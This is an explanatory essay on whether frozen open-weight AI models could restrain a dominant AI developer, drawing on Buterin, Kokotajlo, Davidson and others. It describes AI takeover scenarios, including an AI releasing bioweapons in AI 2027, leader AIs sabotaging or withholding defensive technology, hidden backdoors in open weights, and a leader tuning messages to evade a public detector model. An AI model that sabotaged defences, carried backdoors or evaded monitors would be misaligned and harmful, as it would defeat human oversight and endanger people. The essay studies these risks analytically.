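# Whether stale open-weight models can still constrain a dominant AI developer

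## What a stale open-weight model is and what it might hold in check

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users of the best-known AI systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, send text to a company's computers and get text back, but never possess the model. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model for years, but the copy becomes stale because it stays the same while the leading developer builds better models. If one company or state got far ahead and used its lead to gain control over others, old open-weight models might be the most capable AI it didn't control. It is an open question whether these models would hold it back at all, and whether they would need to be above some level of ability to do so.

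### Weights, and what publishing them allows

A language model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these numbers until the system can predict text and then generate it (Krywko 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). The weights hold most of what the model has learned. Training is the expensive part, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who obtains a copy of the finished weights gets the product of that spending without paying for it.

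Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a recent example. The company put the weights on Hugging Face, the main public library for model files, on 27 July 2026 as a 1.56-terabyte download, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model privately. Moonshot does not see what they type and cannot refuse their requests or cut off their access. They can also fine-tune the model by training it further on their own examples, such as medical notes or text in a language with few speakers. Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. Anyone who has the files can share copies of them.

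Nobody can take back an open-weight release. As Bengio and colleagues explain, hosting sites can delete their own files but not the copies other people have already stored or uploaded elsewhere.

Moonshot AI's licence for K3 grants most of this, including the rights to use, copy, modify, distribute and sell the model. However, a company that sells access to language models and has total revenue above 20 million dollars over twelve months needs a separate agreement for any commercial use, though not for purely internal use. Such terms may do little to restrain anyone determined to ignore them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite the allegation that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it, and they treat technical access to the weights as more pressing than legal restrictions.

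People often call such models "open source", which overstates what outsiders get. Developers who publish weights usually keep back the training data and code, so outsiders can run and adapt the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or fully examine where it came from. They also have no claim on later improvements, and nobody is obliged to repair an old copy. The provider of a closed model can push a fix to every user at once, while the developer of an open one cannot guarantee that anybody will install it. But this also means that nobody can remotely weaken an old copy.

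### A steady lag and a frozen copy

One way to measure how far an open model trails is its lag, the time since a closed model first reached the same level. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of benchmark scores, finds that OpenAI's closed model o1-preview crossed a certain threshold in September 2024 and that R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, crossed it 4.3 months later.

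The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between two models at one moment. Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro three days later. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single index, on which Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 159.4, a gap of just under 8 points.

The lag in months between an open model and the leader can change independently of the gap in ability. If the leader's progress sped up, the best open model could trail by the same few months but by much more ability. If the leader stalled, an old copy would keep ageing without falling further behind in ability. The gap determines what one side can do to the other, although the lag is easy to understand and quote.

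At present, new open releases keep replacing old ones. Moonshot alone published K2 in July 2025, K2 Thinking that November, K2.5 in January 2026, K2.6 in April and K3 in July, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that it added K3.1 Pro in early November. Each model begins to fall behind as soon as it is released, but another arrives before it has fallen very far. This succession, rather than any single model, has kept the lag of the best open model short and roughly steady. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in one estimate and four in the next.

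R1 is an example of how a single model falls behind. Its original weights have not changed since January 2025. They were 4.3 months behind on the day of release and are nearly 27 months behind by December 2026. They are a frozen copy, meaning a set of weights that nobody trains further, so their lag grows by a day each day. This harms hardly anyone, because people who want an open model have much better ones to choose from.

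If open releases stopped, whether because governments forbade them or because developers could no longer afford to give models away, the last good release would age exactly as R1 has, but nothing would replace it. A model is stale when stronger models have overtaken it and no newer open release has replaced it. The best open model in any given month is already a little stale, but the case that matters here is the one where no replacement ever comes. If the last release trailed by four months when releases stopped and its holders didn't improve it, it would trail by sixteen months a year later. The small lag that people quote today is therefore a poor guide to how outsiders would fare, because it depends on a continuing supply of new open models.

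A model can be stale even if its holders continue to train it. How much that training could narrow the gap with newer models is a separate question.

### The leader, and what it keeps to itself

The frontier leader is the developer or state with the most capable AI, including unreleased models. A consolidator is a frontier leader that tries to turn its advantage into lasting control over others. A company that used its models to make governments unable to function without it would be a consolidator, and so would a government that used its AI to subdue its rivals. Most of what is known about competition between AI developers concerns leaders who want customers. Pressures that restrain a seller, such as the fear of losing business to a cheaper product, may restrain a consolidator much less.

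The comparison should include the leader's unreleased models because the leader can still use them to write software, plan an operation or help train their successors. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described an unreleased system called "Model 2". Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that the company saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, used the model heavily in-house and had no plan to release it. A year earlier, AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) pointed to an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition but would not be available to the public for months.

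It is hard to say how much capability the leading developers hold back. "Noticeable improvement" is vague, and Model 2 may not be a great leap, since Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. But the public gap is best read as a minimum, because leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimate may understate the true gap.

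The other side of the comparison includes only models whose weights outsiders have. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own applications before it published the weights, and until then it could withdraw access to the model.

### Four ways an old copy could constrain a consolidator

The most obvious way a stale open-weight model constrains the leader is by giving people an alternative to its service. When K3's weights came out, the founder of OsmanticAI, a North American start-up, called it a local version of Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, and urged others to download it. He wrote that nobody could ever take his Fable 5 away now, according to *Kimi K3开源！2.8万亿参数砸向全球，硅谷巨头看傻了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. Such a copy gives users what economists call an outside option, meaning what a party can get by walking away from a deal. A leader that raises its prices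 or attaches conditions to its service will lose users once the old copy becomes the better bargain.

Old copies might also help people defend themselves. A hospital's IT staff could use one to detect fraudulent emails and to find security flaws in the hospital's software before an intruder does. Bengio and colleagues list both among the ways AI can strengthen defence. They add that attackers can also use a tool that finds flaws, and that the balance between attackers and defenders remains uncertain.

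An old model can also make coercion harder. Suppose a newspaper uses the leader's service to translate and search its documents. A consolidator can hobble the paper just by closing its account, and until then might be able to read whatever the reporters upload. If the paper runs an old model on its own machines, the consolidator has to seize the machines or threaten the staff, which is slower and harder to hide. The old model can be much worse than the leader's, as long as it is good enough for the paper's work. But it doesn't protect the paper from a consolidator that is willing to send the police.

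Finally, an old copy can help its holders build better AI. A university group that can't afford to train a large model from scratch can adapt published weights instead. The model can also do some of the development work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* reports that late in K3's development, an early version of the model handled most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on its chips. But a university with the same weights and far fewer machines than Moonshot would get less out of them.

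Age affects some of these four more than others. A model that can draft a tenancy agreement today will still be able to draft one in five years, however good the leader's model has become. Defence depends on the opponent, so a model that finds the weaknesses last year's attackers would have used may miss the ones this year's attackers will use. Much of the disagreement over old copies is about which of these cases a struggle with a consolidator would resemble.

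### Chips and power

A model's files are useful only to someone who can run them, which for a large model takes specialised chips and electricity. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. It sends each fragment of text through only 16 of 896 specialised blocks, known as experts, so about 104 billion parameters are active at each step. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next fragment may need different experts and all of them must be accessible. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold about one per cent of the files. A user on Hugging Face describes eight of Nvidia's largest chips, with 288 gigabytes of memory each, as basically the minimum Nvidia set-up. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, as quoted in Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026).

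Smaller open models run on much less hardware, and people who want K3 can rent it. On the day of the release, Willison found seven providers offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to them. But access to a rented copy depends on the firm that hosts it, and a consolidator could pressure a few hosting firms far more easily than thousands of private owners. Moonshot's experience shows that weights are of little use without enough computers to run them. Krywko reports that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3, before it had released the weights, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. The number of downloads is therefore a poor measure of how much AI outsiders could use against a leader with its own data centres.

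### Three views

There are three views on whether old copies of open-weight models would hold a consolidator back. The first is that they limit even a leader far ahead, because people who can meet their own needs with an old model depend less on the leader and are harder to coerce. The second is that a long enough lead makes them irrelevant, since the leader can then get what it wants whether or not anyone else has an old model. The third is that old copies constrain a consolidator if they are above some threshold of capability, even when the leader has moved far beyond them, but have no effect below it, however many people hold them.

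## The view that old copies still limit a leader

On this view, an old model can be useful against a stronger one even if it cannot beat it. A leader who wants lasting control has to overcome many separate defences, while the defenders only have to make the attempt difficult or its outcome uncertain. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a detailed argument of this kind in July 2025. He was writing about AI spread among many parties, and his reasoning only partly applies to stale models.

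### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. In its darker ending OpenBrain, a fictional American company, wrongly believes it has made its AI safe. By mid-2030 an AI system named Consensus-1 controls the world. It releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed, then triggers them and kills almost everyone within hours. In this story an AI takes power instead of a company or a government, but the defenders face much the same problem.

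In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objected that the leader's powers grow enormously in the scenario while everyone else's economic and defensive abilities stay roughly where they were. He thinks this contradicts the scenario's own timeline, which includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029, because a world that can do that should also be much better at protecting itself. Buterin expects slower progress but accepts the scenario's pace for the sake of argument and asks what happens if both sides get powerful AI.

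Buterin starts with the plague, and suggests that cleaner air might cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold. Telling people immediately that they are infected, so that they can isolate, might cut it threefold, and even a crude boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an eighteenfold reduction, which he thinks would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. Sensors that detect unfamiliar viruses would also make it hard to release one secretly. These figures are rough guesses, and Buterin says they don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules).

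He claims that a high probability of even partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position from launching such an attack, though he doesn't expect humans to come through one unharmed. This greatly lowers the standard that defences have to meet. A city's air filters, for example, don't need to save everyone if they leave the attacker unsure of fully succeeding. How much doubt is enough depends on what the attacker stands to gain and lose.

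Buterin says this works only if three things are true. Local authorities that the leader doesn't control must run physical security. The leader must be unable to hack every country's or city's defences at once. And it must not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He thinks the first condition may or may not hold, depending on whether governments all rely on one supplier or choose local and open-source technology.

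Buterin expects defenders to win against hackers eventually. If everyone has excellent tools for finding flaws in software, developers will run them before release and leave attackers little to exploit. He concedes that in the short term an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug finder would find many flaws, and that his optimism is unusual among security experts.

To counter persuasion, Buterin proposes AI that runs on people's own devices and is designed explicitly to serve their interests. He points to Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone, as an early example. Someone facing a superhuman persuader would then have an analyser that was only slightly less capable. It might flag, for example, that a moving appeal for emergency powers left out who would hold them. Buterin admits that getting everyone to use such tools within a few years would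 be very difficult. He thinks it may be enough to equip the people who make important decisions, such as politicians, civil servants and some programmers.

### How much of this holds for a frozen copy

Buterin's whole argument is conditional, because he writes that defence becomes unrealistic if a single actor pulls far ahead and nobody else is "at least somewhat keeping up". In his examples, the defenders do keep up. The world's second-strongest AI installs the air filters, and the analyser is nearly as clever as the persuader. A frozen copy may be close enough for a while, but the leader eventually moves too far ahead, and Buterin doesn't say how far that is. His essay is therefore a good argument for spreading strong AI widely, but a weaker one for relying on copies people have already downloaded.

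Physical defences hold up best as the attacker's AI improves. An air filter works equally well whether that AI is one year ahead or ten, although a stronger attacker might find a weapon that filters don't stop. But an old model would do only part of the work, such as design and planning. Cities would also need factories, electricians and money, and they would need to start early.

Old models could partly protect software. They would miss flaws that the leader's newer tools can find, but developers could still use them to find and fix the easier ones. Formal verification, or mathematically proving that a program has a certain property, should stay useful for longer. A correct proof stays correct however capable the attacker becomes, though it covers only the property that someone thought to prove.

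Being out of date weakens the analyser most. A model can check whether a link leads to a bank's website without being as capable as the scammer's model, but it might need to be as capable to detect subtle, personal manipulation. The leader can also download a public model, so it could test thousands of versions of a message on its own copy and send only one that the model fails to flag. Users could make this harder by fine-tuning their copies and keeping the results private.

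Buterin later tried to build something close to the loyal local AI he had proposed. *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (Buterin, 2026) describes running a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a high-end laptop. The model wrote a flashcard app and the game Snake on the first attempt, but it couldn't write a difficult cryptographic function even after repeated corrections. Buterin eventually sent the problem to Claude, which solved it at once. He concluded that laptop models already handle "bounded" tasks such as transcription, translation and summarising well, but that programming and intellectual work will always benefit from more intelligence.

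For those harder tasks, he would like the local model to remove private details and then consult a stronger model elsewhere. That protects his privacy but leaves him dependent on whoever runs the stronger model, and a consolidator could refuse to answer. But his test understates what outsiders could do, because a group with a server room could run a much larger open model than a laptop can.

One part of Buterin's set-up might remain useful as the model gets older. His AI agent can read his messages but can't send any to other people until he confirms them. When he tested this with an email that looked like a scam, the model refused to send it the first time and advised him to reconsider the second time. His general rule is that a risky action should need approval from both the human and the model, because he hopes they fail in different ways. An old model is useful in this role as long as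 it catches some of the mistakes its user misses. The user's approval still matters because the leader can download the model and practise getting past it, but can't do the same with the user.

Some old copies have value that doesn't depend on the leader. Willison (2025), in *How to run an LLM on your laptop*, repeats an account of the USB stick on which he keeps a couple of open models in case civilisation collapses. He compares it to a "weird, condensed, faulty version of Wikipedia". Such copies are insurance against losing access, so they would limit a consolidator whose main threat was to cut people off, but not one that could take what it wanted by force.

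The strongest challenge to the deterrence argument also concerns force. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) replied to Buterin's essay point by point. He accepted that good defences could prevent a sudden, total victory, and said that real events would probably be messier than his scenario. But he denied that such defences would stop Consensus-1 from winning a war. Even if France's power grid could resist superintelligent hackers, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies. The failure of a quick strike may not deter a leader that is confident of winning a long war. Deterrence would then depend on how much the leader minded the losses and delay.

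### Who would build the defences

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, raised a more basic problem in the same discussion. He had not yet read Buterin's essay and was addressing anyone who expects gradual progress to keep defensive AI ahead of destructive AI. Some people had developed psychosis after long use of chatbots, and he asked where the AI was that could talk them out of it and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even the Covid-19 pandemic had not led to a shutdown of gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, let alone to heavy investment in defences against the next threat.

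This objection applies to old weights as well. A model on a hard drive protects nobody until someone turns it into a tool and persuades people to use it. Buterin partly agrees, since he describes what should happen and then asks whether it will. His best reply is that people will already pay for some defences, such as protection from scams. Having the weights would also help a team that starts work in a crisis, because it would not need to train a model first. It would still need time, which it might not have if the leader moves fast.

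Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argued that the defensive technologies would have to come from the best AI systems, which in *AI 2027* all belong to one coalition. If one of these technologies would block a takeover, those AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. He thought Buterin's picture required many more independent powers. Even hundreds of AI companies might not be independent enough, because they would train their models on similar data with similar methods.

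Kokotajlo made the same point about the analyser, writing that by the time decision-makers needed one, no rival company would have an AI that was both trustworthy and only slightly weaker than the leader's. He imagines the leading companies absorbing or crushing their competitors during 2028. This is also how he answers the charge that his scenario contradicts itself, since the many wonderful technologies in it come almost entirely from the leaders' own systems.

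Tom Davidson, another participant, was less pessimistic. He suggested that OpenBrain's staff could ask the AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the staff would have reason to suspect the AI. Kokotajlo replied that such omissions rarely persuade enough people. He said that OpenAI does not pursue many of the reforms that would limit its own power, and people do not generally agree that this proves bad intentions. Davidson conceded that a real company probably wouldn't make the effort. The two also disagree about whether a six-month lead would be decisive.

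A frozen copy partly addresses Demski's concern, although nobody in the discussion brought it up. If people downloaded a model before the leader's AI became dangerous, that AI cannot have tampered with their copy or told it to hold back. Officials could ask the copy to criticise the leader's proposals or to draw up a separate list for Davidson's test. But it might be too weak to find the flaw in a plan from a much more capable system. It might not be fully independent either. Buterin warns that a developer can train a hidden backdoor into an open-weight model, and a model trained on the leader's outputs could share some of the leader's blind spots.

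### Open weights as a check on power

Another case for open weights, older and more political, concerns who gets to use the technology. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made it in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* in July 2023, when governments were discussing licences for powerful models. He argued that licensing and surveillance would concentrate power by leaving the best models only to groups rich enough to train them or unscrupulous enough to steal them. He feared that such groups could become more powerful than any state. The harm he describes comes from being shut out of the most powerful technology, and people who hold only an old copy are still shut out of it.

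Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, addressed more directly how close the models would have to be. He wrote in 2024 that governments and institutions with more computing power could check bad actors with less, as long as everyone had "similar generations of models", according to TIME. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a US policy specialist, responded that not all large actors are benevolent. His objection is a serious problem for using Zuckerberg's argument against a consolidator, because if everyone has similar models, the side with the most computing power has the advantage, and that side is likely to be the leader.

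Zuckerberg's later statements show how easily the supply of open models could end. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In August 2026 Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer and promised to publish the stronger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). In an essay published at the same time, Zuckerberg warned against concentrated control of superintelligence. PPC Land quotes the essay's claim that the balance of power will favour large institutions over individuals if labs that build for institutions lead. That claim is about which labs lead, and it gives no reason to think that an old Meta model would restrain the leading lab.

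In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks (2025) explicitly addresses trailing models and doesn't think they are enough. He observes that American companies were converging on releasing the weights of models behind the frontier and keeping their best models closed. OpenAI, for example, released its open model GPT-OSS two days before the more capable GPT-5, which it kept closed. Brooks warns that this would lead to "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies have to rent essential tools from a few companies. He argues that if useful applications need frontier models, people need "equally capable open alternatives".

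An old copy still provides some of the benefits he lists, such as privacy and the freedom to inspect and adapt a model, because these don't require equality. How much they matter depends on the condition in Brooks's argument, since plenty of useful work may not need the best model.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski (2026), a co-founder of the software company Databricks, gives an example of what people risk when they rent access to a model. He recalls that Anthropic adopted a policy that could quietly worsen its model's answers when users seemed to be training a competing system. The company reversed the policy after criticism. Nobody could do this to a copy on a user's own machine. But Konwinski proposes a well-funded research commons, shared by universities and companies, that works at the frontier, which is very different from a set of weights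 that nobody improves. He admits that the commons couldn't match the largest labs' budgets and hopes that scarcity would push it towards ideas they had overlooked.

Konwinski is encouraged by the internet, which stayed open because particular people chose to build it on open protocols. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) less hopefully compares AI with the computers of the 1970s. Those machines became smaller and more dispersed, whereas AI systems are growing and moving into ever larger data centres. If that continues, fewer people will be able to run a strong model even when its weights are free.

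### Dean Ball's objection

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, objects to the world that some supporters of open weights seem to want. After Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, he wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism" and called this future "a dystopian hellscape", as Krywko reports. In the same post he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI progress.

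Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, thinks the comparison with communism is a poor one but agrees that open weights slow the leading labs. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he explains that strong open models force closed labs to accept lower profit margins. This leaves the labs less money for their next models and lowers their valuations, which makes it harder to raise more. Lambert welcomes this because it weakens the concentration of power and gives society more time to adapt. He doesn't expect it to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies.

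Ball therefore concedes that open weights can limit a leader even when nobody uses them to resist it. He works for a company that loses money when they do, so he has a reason to dislike the effect, but Lambert has no such stake and describes it in much the same way. The effect depends on customers seeing the open model as a substitute, though, and Lambert warns that the ability to customise open models can become "moot" if closed ones get too far ahead. If K3 were the last open release, it would still hold down the price of the work it can do, but the leader could charge whatever customers would pay for everything else.

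## The view that a long enough lead makes old copies irrelevant

People who think old copies will stop mattering can accept that everyone will soon have a model as good as today's best, because by then the leader will have a better one. They argue that only the difference between the two models matters in a struggle for control, and that this difference grows for as long as the leader keeps improving.

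### Why AI can spread while the leader stays ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) explains how both things can happen at once. Training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper because chips and algorithms improve. The cost of training a model to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, fell from over 1,000 dollars in 2017 to 5 dollars by 2021.

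As training costs fall, more developers can reach any given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Developers who spend as much as before also get better models, which is the performance effect. Suppose a large company spends 1 billion dollars on training and a small one spends 10 million, and training then becomes ten times as efficient. The small company can now train a model that would have cost 100 million dollars, and the large one can train a model that would have cost 10 billion. The small company may now match the world's best model from a few years ago, but the large one still spends a hundred times as much.

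The example assumes that both companies keep their budgets constant and get the same improvements at the same time. In practice, the largest investors have raised their spending faster than others, and they can keep some discoveries secret. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few innovations that help large training runs more than small ones, so a small developer that copied them would benefit less.

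The owner of a frozen copy gets neither effect, because both come from training new models. Heim and Pilz point out in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that publishing weights lets other people skip the cost of training. But each release does this only once, for the model published at that time.

How much a lead matters depends on the task. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one would add little. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling, and contrast it with contests that only one side can win, such as high-speed trading or a court case, where even a small advantage can bring a large reward. The argument that old copies become irrelevant assumes that a struggle for control is this kind of contest.

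Even if everyone had equally good models, the leader would still have more computing power, which was the problem with Zuckerberg's argument. Pilz and colleagues propose that large investors could use this advantage to protect the public from people who misuse AI, but a consolidator could also use it against people who resist.

### The arithmetic of a lead

If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them never changes. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, gives the example of an American economy eight times the size of Britain's. If both grow equally fast, the American economy will still be eight times as large in a century.

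A lead can widen in relative terms when growth is faster than exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Davidson expects such growth once AI and robots can do all kinds of work. An economy could then spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output, and a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one. He models an economy's size at time t as Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is its starting size and k is how strongly size feeds back into growth.

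The table applies this formula to a leader that starts at 10 and a rival that starts at 9, with k set to 0.01 and time in years. The frozen copy also starts at 9 but doesn't grow. The sizes could represent economic output or effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms).

| Year | Leader | Growing rival | Frozen copy | Leader's size relative to rival | Leader's size relative to frozen copy |
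|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 20 | 16 | 9 | 1.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 9 | 100 | 47 | 9 | 2.1 times | 11 times |
| 9.9 | 1,000 | 83 | 9 | 12 times | 111 times |

The formula makes the leader infinitely large in year 10, so no real developer could follow it for long. But it shows how a lead of about 10% can become twelvefold as growth speeds up.

The type of growth matters much less for the frozen copy. Suppose the leader and its rival both grow exponentially, doubling in size every year. The leader stays 1.1 times the size of its rival, but after ten years it is more than a thousand times the size of the frozen copy. Continued exponential growth is enough for the rival to keep pace, but the owner of a frozen copy has to hope that the leader stops growing or that size stops being useful. There is some reason to hope for this, since a thousand times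 the effective compute doesn't make a model a thousand times as capable.

Buterin, whose case for defence depends on others keeping up, made the same point about growth in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He thought the worst case would be a sudden leap, such as discovering nanotechnology or a way to increase computing power a hundredfold. Whoever made the leap could find the other possible improvements first and then take over. He doubted that competitors would stay "within sight of each other" in such a race.

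### When a lead becomes decisive

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination", whether or not the leader uses it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely, and treats it as deeply uncertain whether AI could provide such an advantage. A consolidator might not need one, since it could do great harm by controlling a single country.

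Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a leader could gain a decisive advantage without any sudden leap. He was answering people who expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution sped up 10 to 100 times, with many countries and companies advancing together. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. For example, Germany's forces of 1939 would have overwhelmed the armies of 1910, and iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade. At 10 to 100 times the speed, thirty years of progress would take between about four months and three years.

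No country got thirty years ahead of the others during the Industrial Revolution, because ideas leaked. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo thought that an AI company could keep secrets better than a whole economy, and would only need to do so for a few years. Even with spies inside the American atomic bomb project, the Soviet Union did not build its own bomb until four years after the United States did. Assuming gradual but rapid AI progress, Kokotajlo put the chance that a single AI project would become able to dominate the world at 30 per cent or more.

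He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a serious mistake in this argument by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares the leader and its rival to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, the growing rival in the table reaches each size about thirteen months after the leader.

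If most new ideas are public, they speed up both the leader and the follower, and the follower's delay shrinks. A company that made only a small part of the world's progress would therefore struggle to stay three years ahead once progress sped up. Kokotajlo concluded that a decisive advantage is less likely when many developers contribute to progress. He still thought that a company that started with 30 per cent of the important research could probably get one.

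A frozen copy doesn't improve, so it falls further behind in both capability and time. Kokotajlo's correction is therefore reassuring for rival developers but not for people who have only the last open release. On his original figures, their model could go from almost current to the equivalent of thirty years out of date in as little as four months.

The historical comparison probably overstates what that would mean. It is between whole armed forces, whereas people with an old AI model would still have modern armies, banks and courts. Some old weapons, such as nuclear missiles from the 1980s, also still deter countries with far better technology.

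*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a large enough lead in AI would overcome even nuclear deterrents. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he imagines robot factories that produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Even if he is right, the leader would still need time to build the factories.

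### How fast a leader could pull away

The fastest route is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves the software behind AI and progress keeps accelerating without additional chips or human researchers. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes this from slower feedback loops that involve hardware. A software intelligence explosion would suit a consolidator because it could happen inside one company's existing data centres.

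*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimated in October whether recent progress is fast enough to start an intelligence explosion. In the paper's model, this requires AI both to take over a growing share of research tasks and to get more work out of each chip. If AI took over more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same number of chips would have to cover more and more work. Efficiency gains alone wouldn't be enough either, because the tasks that still needed people would slow the research down.

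Tadepalli finds that AI is probably taking over research tasks fast enough for progress to accelerate, but that efficiency gains are "on the knife-edge". Each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and progress accelerates only if that number is above 2. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across the range of published evidence, an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The model also leaves out the possibility that a shortage of chips for training and experiments would stop the process, which is a reason to think 49 per cent is too high.

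A leader might become dominant through economic growth even without a software explosion. Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach tens of per cent a year and that the leading side's economy would dwarf the others within a decade. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year, for example, would be almost fourteen times as large after ten years.

Forethought argues that a country with a quarter of world output, like the United States today, couldn't outgrow everyone else on its own, because the others could trade among themselves and form a larger economy. It would first need more than half of world output. Davidson thinks this is possible, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

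Davidson sees copying as a bigger obstacle. Followers can buy a robot and take it apart, or train their own AI on what the leader's AI produces. American companies would also want to sell to foreign factories, because most of the world's machines and workers are abroad. He therefore expects a leading country to outgrow the world only if it makes a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology spreading. A small group that had seized power, or an alliance that wanted to shut out its rivals, might make that effort.

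*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) goes further and argues that leads in AI don't last, partly because rapid gains in efficiency help capabilities spread. But this spread produces new rival models, so it is a reason to expect that outsiders won't have to rely on a frozen copy. It is little help in predicting how they would fare if they did.

Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the world, which has about $400 trillion of machines, buildings and other physical capital. Suppose a company acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before a competitor matches its AI. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion by then. But Davidson had estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double once AI could do all human work. At that rate, the company would have less than $2 trillion after nine months and would need nearly nine years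 to reach $400 trillion. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because a software explosion would give the company much more capable AI than he had assumed.

A lead can also become permanent without an explosion. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulates competition between a leader and a follower. In some runs the gap fades as technology spreads. In others the leader uses its AI widely, learns from that use and invests the profits in more computing power, until the follower can no longer catch up. The follower has a much better chance of preventing this if it acts while the gap is small.

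Sytsma models the quality of each side's AI separately from how widely each side uses it. An old open-weight model could help a follower use AI more widely, but not improve the quality of its best AI. It might therefore be most useful in the early years, when companies and public agencies could start using it before the gap became too wide.

### Six months behind

In the July 2025 discussion of Buterin's essay, Kokotajlo feared that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose, because the stronger AI might think of an attack they had missed or sabotage their preparations. He would have been more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader. Even then, he expected that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months.

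Davidson replied that the physical infrastructure would take years to roll out, so "a 6 month delay seems fine". By the time the leader was ready to use its factories and weapons, a rival six months behind would have AI almost as good.

Davidson and Kokotajlo returned to the question in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. Davidson estimated that in a fast software explosion, a six-month gap would amount to about a millionfold difference in effective compute. This might be like having a thousand times as many researchers who were also much cleverer and thought four times as fast. Kokotajlo compared the gap to a fifty-year lead in military technology.

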